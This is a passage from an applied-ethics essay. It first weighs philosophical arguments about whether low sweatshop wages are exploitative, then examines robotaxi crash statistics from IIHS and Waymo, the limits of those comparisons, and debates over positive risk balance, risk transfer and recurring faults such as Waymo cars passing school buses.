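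Horton tried to remove the difference. In his example, Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks, which is about 63 cents an hour. His labour is worth far more to you, say $5,000, so you could spend up to $4,000 on shorter hours and better conditions and be no worse off than if you had never met him. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when you can do so at no cost to anyone and without breaking any other moral rule. On this view, both the sweatshop deal and refusing to deal with Bob at all are wrong.

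This gives up premise 1 for any employer who could break even on better terms, including one who stays at home. Muñoz objects that breaking even isn't always possible. Many foreign women in Hong Kong do domestic work for 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the city if they quit and can't find a new employer within two weeks. The government probably has no idea which better terms would leave the city no worse off, and such terms might be politically impossible. Horton could answer that the arrangement isn't wrong in that case. Muñoz replies that it still looks like taking unfair advantage of people.

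Faraci appeals to fairness instead. He imagines an owner who pays an employee too little to live on, although his wage is a small fraction of the profit from his work and she could easily pay more. Powell and Zwolinski, two leading defenders of sweatshops, ask why helping someone a little should oblige anyone to help more. Faraci agrees that this would be strange if the owner were only giving help. A rule that you needn't give to charity, but must give a tenth of your income if you give anything, would be bizarre. But the owner and the employee produce something together, and Faraci thinks she keeps too much of it. She owes him a fair share only because they work together, so she would have no such duty if she hired nobody.

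Kates thinks this begs the question, because defenders of sweatshops also care about fairness and believe the market wage is fair. He compares sweatshop production to making a cake. If I bake a cake alone, I may give you as small a slice as I like, but if I supply the oven and ingredients and you do the baking, the cake is ours and I can't decide your share by myself. There would be no cake without my oven, but there would also be none without your baking. Sweatshop owners and workers also make their products together, so each has a claim to a share. Following the philosopher John Broome, Kates holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

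This explains why the worker can complain but an even poorer farmhand, who would benefit more from the money, cannot. But Kates doesn't say how large the worker's share should be, so we can't use his argument alone to show that a particular wage is too low. The argument also applies only to people who helped make the thing in dispute. Kates accepts that shops that raise the price of water after a disaster don't exploit their customers in his sense, though he thinks there may be other grounds for criticism. By the same reasoning, a boat owner who charges a drowning man $10,000 for a place on board wouldn't be exploiting him, which many people will find harder to accept.

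Defenders of sweatshops can grant all this and still dispute the size of the owner's share. Faraci quotes Powell and Zwolinski on a pair of Reebok shoes that sells for about $100, of which the worker who made it receives $1. They say that most of the rest goes on advertising, shops, materials and transport, and that the profit is no higher than in other competitive industries. If so, the owner may not be keeping an unfair share. Faraci thinks this is a better defence than the nonworseness claim because it directly addresses the complaint about unfairness.

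### Consent to less than one's share

Powell and Zwolinski also reply that even if working together creates a duty to pay more, the worker can waive it, and would rather do so than lose the job. Faraci compares this to a debt. If I owe you $100 and offer you $50, you may take it because you have no way of getting the rest, but I still owe you the other $50. The comparison is persuasive if the worker has a claim to the higher wage before she signs, which defenders of sweatshops doubt.

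Kates argues that workers shouldn't waive the claim, because each one who does weakens the bargaining position of others holding out for a fair wage. That may well be true where jobs are scarce. But Kates had granted that the deal has no bad effects on third parties. If the waiver harms other workers, the nonworseness claim doesn't apply, so the reply doesn't solve the original puzzle.

Kates also accepts that a worker's claim to a fair wage isn't absolute. Brian Berkey has described an employer who can hire either a very poor applicant or a well-off one. Hiring the poor applicant at an unfair wage might be better, all things considered, than hiring the well-off applicant at a fair one. Kates can agree, because he thinks other values sometimes outweigh the duty not to exploit. The employer would still need to explain why she couldn't hire the poor applicant at a fair wage.

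### Wrong to offer, wrong to forbid

Suppose that the low wage is wrong. It doesn't follow that a government should ban it or that consumers should boycott the factory. Faraci argues that an offer can be wrong to make and also wrong for others to prevent. The employer and the outsider face different options:

| Outcome | Open to the employer? | Open to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| The worker has a badly paid job | Yes | Yes, by not interfering |
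| The worker has no job | Yes | Yes, by a ban or boycott |
| The worker has a fairly paid job | Yes | Only by forcing the employer to hire |

Faraci assumes that any outside pressure would make the employer withdraw the offer. He also holds that nobody may force her to hire, since she is permitted not to. Outsiders can then choose only between a bad job and no job, so they should not interfere. The employer has no such excuse, because she can pay fairly. Likewise, if nobody else can reach the drowning man and the boat owner won't lower the price, bystanders should let the sale go ahead, but the owner still acts wrongly in charging $10,000.

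Zwolinski's early defence of sweatshops was compatible with this. In 2007 he argued mainly that outsiders shouldn't deprive workers of their jobs, and he treated whether sweatshops were morally evil as a separate question. Faraci complains that later writers on both sides conflated the two questions.

An act's good results don't always give outsiders a reason to allow it. Most people think outsiders should stop a surgeon from killing one patient to save five others with the organs. Sweatshops differ because the workers whom employers wrong are also the people who would lose most from a ban.

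The argument against interference depends heavily on the assumption that the employer would leave. Suppose 100 people earn $4 a day in a factory and could earn $2 elsewhere, and a new law raises the minimum to $5. If 90 of them keep their jobs, the workers' total gain over their alternatives rises from $200 a day to $270. If only 50 do, it falls to $150. The total gain increases if at least 67 people keep their jobs, although those who lose them are worse off than before. A regulator has to estimate how many employers will leave, but an employer deciding what to pay knows whether she would.

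### Citing one's own refusal

The employer may answer that she was never going to pay a fair wage, so the realistic alternative to the low-wage job is that she hires nobody. A rescuer who dislikes one of the swimmers could likewise say that pressing the Both button was never a realistic alternative.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a related question in 1986 using the case of Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, purely out of habit, and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, a less expert reviewer will do the job.

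Jackson and Pargetter thought the professor should decline. They were actualists, who judge an option by what would actually happen if the person took it. Possibilists judge it by whether it belongs to the best course of action the person could follow, so they say the professor should accept. But their advice predictably leads to the worst outcome, while actualism lets the professor's laziness excuse him from a task a more diligent colleague would have to take on. Jackson and Pargetter agreed that he ought to accept and write, and denied only that he ought to accept, given what he would do next.

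Actualism doesn't excuse the rescuer for refusing to save both swimmers. An actualist would ask what would happen if she pressed Both, and the boat would pick up both swimmers. Her case differs from the professor's because accepting the invitation doesn't get the review written. He would have to write it later, and he won't. The rescuer needs no later effort, so her refusal to save both is a choice she is making now. The same is true of an employer who could sign a fair contract today.

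The excuse is stronger when the failure lies in the future. Suppose an employer could persuade farmers to leave their land by promising them fair wages next year, but knows he would break the promise. An actualist would tell him not to make it, and perhaps to offer a lower wage that he would really pay. That is sensible advice for limiting the damage, but it doesn't make him blameless, since he could keep the promise if he chose to.

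In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) makes a similar distinction about Horton's children. Saving only one is wrong, but it is conditionally permissible: permissible given that you won't save both. A bystander who can't persuade the rescuer to save both can therefore reasonably shout to her to save at least one. The rescuer can't use the same condition to justify saving only one, because she decides whether it holds.

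It matters who is ruling out the better option. A factory manager who asked the board for fair wages and was refused can truthfully say that the choice is between bad jobs and none. The board members can't, because they could vote for fair wages.

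## Measuring robotaxis against human drivers

In the disputes over embryo research and sweatshops, both sides could mostly accept the facts and argue about what follows from them. With robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves with nobody at the wheel, people also disagree about the facts. The companies that run them claim that they crash less often than human drivers. This claim is premise 2 of the comparative argument, and in principle anyone can check it by counting crashes and dividing by miles. (Whether fewer crashes, or a "positive risk balance", would be enough to justify robotaxis is a separate question.)

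In practice, crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare. Until June 2025, American robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. A human driver who did the same would probably not report it. Nearly all the evidence also concerns a single company, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Its competitors publish little or nothing about how many miles their cars drive.

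### The Insurance Institute's count

An outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, between July 2021 and December 2024. They narrowed these down as follows:

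| What the researchers kept | Number |
|---|---|
| All records | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving a Waymo car | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo car with no human driver | 64 |

The researchers narrowed the 736 crashes to 159 by reading each crash's description and asking whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They always counted a crash if an airbag went off, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They kept the maybes, which if anything makes the robotaxis look worse.

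Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in this period, so their 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Police records from the same urban areas show about 900,000 crash involvements for human drivers in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both figures leave out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

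| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin is the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, by 3 per cent in the paper and 4 per cent in the IIHS news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo had only two crashes there, so the result is almost worthless as evidence either way. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48 per cent below the human rate, and with one more, 55 per cent above it.

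The combined figure slightly overstates Waymo's advantage because Waymo's mileage and the human mileage are distributed differently across cities. San Francisco, where human drivers crash relatively rarely per mile, accounts for about a third of Waymo's mileage but only an eighth of the human mileage. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage lowers the human average to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage to 67 per cent.

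The filter greatly lowers Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 crashes. If the researchers had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, over 80 per cent higher than the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, because it would set all Waymo crashes, however minor, against only the human crashes that were reported to the police. But the filter makes the result depend on three people's judgement of short and often partly redacted descriptions.

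Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement against signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found in 68 per cent of the crashes they had marked yes, 42 per cent of the maybes and 16 per cent of the noes. They took this to suggest that their count was, if anything, too high, but that is doubtful. Because there were so many noes, the percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Still, people may be quicker to call the police about a robotaxi than about an ordinary car, and Waymo's advantage would disappear only if nearly half of the excluded driverless Waymo crashes (139 of 308) had been wrongly left out.

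### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison with far more miles behind it. In September 2026 Waymo announced results for driving up to the end of June, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's safety page gives these rates:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
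|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo produced all of these numbers. It counted its crashes from its reports to NHTSA and took its mileage from its own records. Its researchers calculated the human rates from state crash records and traffic data. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and Waymo lets anyone download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is a check on the analysis more than on the data, since Teoh and colleagues also relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions.

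Robotaxis had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the IIHS study and 82 per cent fewer in Waymo's. The studies used very different human crash rates, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.49. For San Francisco, the estimates are 6.71 and 1.27.

### What goes into the human rate

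Part of this gap comes from a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit these cities. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those comparisons don't depend on the estimate.

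Location explains more of the gap. The IIHS figure for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in the city. Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so this weighting raises the human crash rate. Waymo's method seems fairer, because a human driver doing the same work would drive on those streets too. If so, the 35 per cent that IIHS found for San Francisco probably understates Waymo's advantage.

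The Phoenix comparison may be distorted in the other direction. Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so Arizona's records include more of the minor crashes involving human drivers.

Neither group could fully correct for speed. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Waymo's cars may have spent more time on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to check this. However, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for human drivers. If Waymo does more of its driving late at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the comparison makes it look worse than it should. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also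 caution that the results may not apply elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars tend to have better safety equipment. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo tested whether this mattered, using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of the difference, at least in claims.

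A more basic mistake is to compare Waymo's crash rate with human drivers' crashes per mile instead of their crashed vehicles per mile, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is the right comparison because Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes. Using the first would make human drivers' crash rate look over 40 per cent lower than it is.

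### Crashes outside the count

Both comparisons count a crash whoever caused it. To see who did, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. This might suggest that robotaxis stop in ways that surprise other drivers. But in the IIHS data, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they ran into human-driven ones. (That estimate rests on 13 crashes and is compatible with no difference.)

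Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes in which another vehicle, person or object hits its car. It therefore misses some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. After four vehicles had passed it safely, a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, but nothing had touched the Waymo. Waymo has a good reason for requiring contact, since police records don't list an untouched car as part of a crash either. But if robotaxis cause more crashes of this sort than human drivers do, the comparison will miss them.

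### The attentive driver

The human rates in both comparisons include crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a measure of how people actually drive, but add that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". One could instead compare robotaxis with people driving as well as they can. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study is about a third of the human average, so Waymo would beat drivers who crash half as often as average, but not those who crash a quarter as often.

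Nobody can calculate a real crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. Waymo's engineers therefore judge how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a simulated driver. The established model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), represents a driver who is always sober and looking at the danger, and it mainly predicts when that driver would react. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a fuller model, ReD (Reference Driver), which also predicts whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both (Waymo 2026). Waymo describes ReD as a model of a "careful and competent" driver.

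The research behind ReD is a joint project with Delft University of Technology, and four of its seven authors work at Waymo. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published it in *Nature Communications*. They built the model on active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which living things act so as to keep surprise low. At each moment the simulated driver goes through these steps:

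1. It estimates where the other car is and how fast it is moving from the car's apparent size and how quickly that size changes. Changes that are too slow go unnoticed.
2. It predicts a range of paths the other car might take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road.
3. It compares its current plan with these predictions. The worse the plan looks, the faster "surprise" builds up.
4. Once the surprise passes a threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans and picks the one that best balances avoiding a collision against things like keeping its speed and staying in its lane.

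In one test, the simulated driver follows 1.5 seconds behind another car at about 34 miles per hour, and the car in front brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to change its plan and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, a total of 1.4 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in that situation and in a second one, where an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third, where a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. The model reproduced many human results, including failures. When the oncoming car drifted across at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans cut this to 52 per cent. But when the oncoming car came only slightly into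 the lane, the model typically began to steer at least half a second later than people did.

A robotaxi that outperforms ReD would answer the objection that it is only safer than drunk drivers. But the model deliberately includes human limits on perception and planning, so a robotaxi could match it and still hit something that a machine with sensors on every side should have avoided. The model's fit to human data also shows only that it behaves like the people in the simulator, not that those people drove carefully and competently. The three tests compare the model with people, and Waymo's announcement doesn't report how its own cars perform against the model. For now, the published crash rates support only a claim about the average driver.

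### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that even a very large fleet produces little evidence about them. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, who at the time killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in the United States. If cars kill people at a rate *r* per mile, the chance that they drive *m* miles without killing anyone is about e^(−*rm*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *rm* is 3, which takes 275 million miles at the human rate. If a fleet drives that far without a death, its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, with 95 per cent confidence.

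Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), to 271.3 million in June. Earlier in the year Waymo put its pace at more than 4 million miles a week, at which it would have passed 275 million in early July. But 275 million is enough only if nobody has died. The same method gives the mileage needed after one or more deaths:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed (millions) |
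|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
| 3 | 711 |

Each death adds 130 to 160 million miles, or seven to nine months of driving at Waymo's pace. The companies reported no fatal crashes to NHTSA in the period IIHS studied, which ended in 2024. For the years since, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. Its published rates imply three such crashes up to June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, compared with about 58 for an average human driver. At most three crashes in that category were therefore fatal. In November 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported a crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries.

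The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it covers every kind of road. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This counts vehicles in fatal crashes, while Kalra and Paddock counted people killed.) At that rate, an average driver would have about one fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million miles and a one in three chance of having none, so it was unremarkable that Waymo had none by the end of 2024.

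Over 271 million miles, the same driver would have about six fatal crashes on average. If Waymo has had three, there is a 15 per cent chance that an equally dangerous driver would do as well by luck. If it has had one, the chance is below 2 per cent. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. The large fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, unless Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly.

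### Empty cars and added trips

All these rates are per mile, so whether robotaxis reduce the total number of crashes depends on what share of their miles replaces human driving. Under the formula given earlier, the break-even share is the robotaxi crash rate divided by the human rate. With the IIHS rates, that is 1.28 divided by 4.06, so the total falls only if more than about 32 per cent of robotaxi miles replace human driving. The break-even share is 24 per cent in Phoenix, 29 per cent in Los Angeles and 65 per cent in San Francisco. For injury crashes across all four cities, it is 19 per cent.

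Waymo argues that it could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80 per cent, which it calls unrealistic. This applies the percentage to the wrong total. Suppose people in a city drive a billion miles a year, and robotaxis add ten million miles without replacing any. Total driving rises by 1 per cent, but at Waymo's crash rate there are about seven more injury crashes. Crashes increase overall if more than roughly 80 per cent of Waymo's own miles are additional rather than replacing human driving. That still seems unlikely for the fleet as a whole, but it is much easier to imagine than an 80 per cent rise in a city's traffic.

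Robotaxis drive without passengers between fares and on the way to charge, which makes the requirement harder to meet. Nobody has published the share of Waymo's miles that are empty, but 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS count had nobody inside. If empty cars crash as often per mile as occupied ones, about half of the miles were empty. In that case, 63 per cent of the miles with passengers would have to replace human driving to reach the overall 32 per cent. In San Francisco, the requirement wouldn't be met even if every passenger mile replaced human driving.

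This calculation is too harsh on robotaxis if their passengers would otherwise have taken human-driven taxis, because those also run empty between fares, and the robotaxis replace those empty miles too. If the passengers would have taken the bus or walked, the robotaxis replace almost no driving. Waymo says that its service is comparable to human ride-hailing, and it cites studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total traffic. Its customers' stories suggest that the cars replace some human driving and also add new trips. A teenager in Nashville was glad to get home from a concert without troubling his parents, who might otherwise have driven there and back. A federation of blind Texans welcomed the independence the cars give its members, some of whom will now make trips they couldn't make before.

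Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because they have no occupants who could be hurt. In the IIHS data, 81 per cent of the crashes involving empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent for occupied ones. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

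Displacement matters most for Waymo's boldest claim, that at least 841 people have avoided injury because of its cars. The company multiplied the human injury-crash rate by its own mileage, which gives about 1,023 crashes, and subtracted the 182 that its cars were in. This assumes that an average human driver would otherwise have driven all those miles, including those without passengers. If human drivers would have driven only half of them, the number of injury crashes avoided falls from 841 to about 330.

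## Whether fewer crashes are enough to justify robotaxis

If Waymo's figures are right, its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. An early official estimate put American road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or about a hundred a day. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* bases its case for robotaxis on that toll: "The human driver is the control group." On this view, people who want to keep robotaxis off the road until they are nearly perfect overlook the deaths human drivers cause in the meantime.

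### The cost of waiting

Delaying robotaxis by a year can eventually lead to many more deaths than their tiny share of driving today would suggest. Suppose two countries adopt automated cars at the same pace, but one starts a year later. At any later date, the country that started later will have saved fewer lives in total. The difference is the number the other country saved in the most recent year, when the cars were at their safest and most common. If automated cars end up doing 80 per cent of all driving, with 90 per cent fewer deaths per mile, they will save about 26,000 lives a year at today's death toll, so a year's delay will eventually have led to about that many additional deaths.

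Nidhi Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled this in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. Two of their scenarios appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017):

| | Sell the cars when slightly safer | Wait until they are nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
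| Year they become about 90% better | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting 20 years leads to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most of them.

Much of this follows from the assumptions. Users of RAND's model enter their own guesses about how fast automated cars will spread and improve, and the model calculates the deaths each year with and without them. If the cars are safer than human drivers from the start and only get better, every mile they take over saves lives. Waiting could then save more lives only if it made the cars spread or improve much faster. The cars introduced later in the table do spread faster, taking 30 years rather than 40 to reach 80 per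 cent of driving, but that doesn't make up for the lost time.

Kalra and Groves also assumed that cars learn mainly by driving on public roads, so a permissive policy makes them safer sooner. Waymo's record gives this little support so far. Skeptic cites a study of Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, which found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, 80 per cent below the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 38 times as far, and its rate was 0.67, or 82 per cent below the human rate. Expansion into new cities may have hidden some improvement, and the researchers calculated the human rate differently for the two comparisons. Still, the change from 80 to 82 per cent is far smaller than the rise from 10 to 90 per cent in RAND's first scenario.

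The same record makes a strict standard look less harmful. Kalra and Groves treated a 75 per cent improvement as one of the thresholds that might be worth waiting for. Waymo passed that threshold for injury crashes with a few thousand cars in a handful of cities, without putting automated cars on general sale. The options in 2020 therefore included letting a small fleet into a city and watching it closely, as well as selling mediocre cars to everyone or waiting until 2040.

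A 10 per cent threshold is also almost impossible to check in advance. At the human death rate Kalra used in 2016, a fleet that was 10 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles for a 50 per cent chance of showing it from deaths alone. At Waymo's pace earlier this year, that would take more than a century. Kalra said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

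Nor did she recommend releasing cars the moment they beat the average driver. She warned that one bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and thought the right answer probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company and had worked on Google's project, and said that neither he nor those companies had influenced the report.)

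### Positive risk balance

Under a 2017 rule from an ethics commission set up by the German government, licensing automated driving systems is not justifiable unless they promise at least to reduce harm compared with human driving (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). This requirement to cause less harm overall is called "positive risk balance", a term that comes from the commission.

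The words "not unless" in the rule make a positive balance necessary for a licence, but not sufficient. Under another of the commission's rules, a positive balance can make the remaining risks acceptable if they are technologically unavoidable. That rule doesn't cover a danger the manufacturer could remove with a software update. According to Koopman and Widen, however, the industry typically argues that an expected fall in deaths is enough to justify putting the cars on the road.

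Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, and William Widen, a law professor, accept positive risk balance but want a fairer comparison. Suppose that automated cars have 10 per cent fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer might even drive worse than a person in the same car, with the brakes making up for its worse driving. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". If the computer does drive worse, the best option is the new car with a human driver. Waymo probably doesn't depend on such a subsidy, because its advantage in insurance claims barely shrank when Swiss Re compared it with newer cars.

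*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes safety as satisfying a set of constraints rather than making one number as small as possible. A car must meet every constraint no matter how safe it is on average, and it can't make up for failing one by doing very well on another.

### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians among them

One constraint forbids risk transfer, a fall in total harm that leaves some group facing more harm than before. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, and that robotaxis then replace human drivers:

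| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 45 | −44% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 35 | +75% |
| Total | 100 | 80 | −20% |

The risk balance is positive. Most people both walk and ride, so many of them will gain more safety in cars than they lose on foot. With these figures, a person is better off if less than about 37 per cent of their present road risk comes from walking. But someone who never gets into a car faces 75 per cent more danger and gets no safety in return. That person can reasonably object, and so can the parents of a child who walks to school. The system does not meet Hansson's final proposal, which requires it to work to each of these people's advantage.

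A defender of robotaxis can reply that refusing them also decides who dies. Refusal would save 15 pedestrians a year but let 35 more people in vehicles die, and those people have just as much reason to object. The existing division of risk isn't obviously fair either, since human drivers have always endangered people who don't own cars. This reply is strong if the city really has only these two options.

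The city may have other options. Suppose it could keep robotaxis out of the streets where most people walk, and that 20 pedestrians and 65 people in vehicles would then die each year. The total would be 85, so five more people would die than if the city accepted the transfer. Someone who counts only the total should reject this plan. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, is willing to accept this kind of loss. He thinks public acceptance will begin with cars that may save somewhat fewer lives but meet the other constraints.

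Koopman and Widen often defend their conditions by predicting what the public will accept. Given Kalra's worry about a backlash, such predictions should matter even to people who only want to minimise deaths. But they don't show that a transfer of risk is wrong. The public might tolerate a very unfair transfer to a small group that nobody listens to, and the group's complaint would be as valid as if the public had objected.

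There is no sign so far that Waymo's cars shift risk in this way. Skeptic cites a study of 56.7 million driverless miles that looked at 11 types of crash separately, which matters because an overall crash rate can't reveal such a shift. The study found no statistically significant increase in any type, though this is fairly weak evidence about the rare ones.

Engineers could also deliberately program a car to shift harm from some people to others, such as by swerving into one pedestrian to save several passengers. Koopman and Widen suggest a simple rule against this. Once a crash is unavoidable, the car may try to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who wasn't already in danger. They admit that this rule may sometimes lead to more deaths.

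### Negligence and recurring mistakes

An automated car might run a red light and kill a pedestrian while its owner sleeps. A human driver who did this would probably be guilty of negligence, or failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would. A good record would be no defence. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold computer drivers to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible.

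A defender of robotaxis can accept all of that. A patient may sue the best surgeon in the country for one careless operation, but that doesn't mean the hospital should replace her with a worse one. Similarly, a single negligent act by a robotaxi is a reason to hold the manufacturer liable, but not a reason to restrict the cars unless it is part of a pattern.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is such a pattern. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children off. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, past its extended stop arm and close to the children getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. Waymo recalled the software, but School Transportation News reported that the cars kept illegally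 passing school buses in Austin after several attempted fixes.

Skeptic answers that human drivers also pass stopped school buses by the thousands, and asks for a comparison of rates. That is a fair request, but Waymo can correct its whole fleet at once, as Skeptic itself points out, while no one can correct all the separate mistakes of thousands of drivers. If a working fix is available, the company can keep its cars on the road without this danger. Leaving the danger in place is then like pressing a button that saves one swimmer when another button would save both. In Austin the early fixes failed, so the harder question is whether to keep the cars away from school routes until a fix works.

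Koopman calls patterns like this "risk hot spots" and illustrates them with an extreme case. Suppose automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Hardly anyone would simply celebrate the 30,000 lives saved. Part of the outrage would come from the sense that such a uniform fault should be easy to fix. If it were impossible to fix, going back to human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, and the outrage would be a much less reliable guide to whether the cars should be used.

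NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, typically orders a recall because of a specific defect, so a car with a high crash rate but no identifiable defect can stay on sale. Koopman imagines a fleet of robotaxis that drives like the average 18-year-old. It would have no specific defect to justify a recall, but if it took over most of a city's driving, more people would die. A regulator looking only for defects would miss this danger. Requiring a positive risk balance, meaning that robotaxis cause less harm than human drivers, would rule out such a fleet.

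### Safety standards and fair testing

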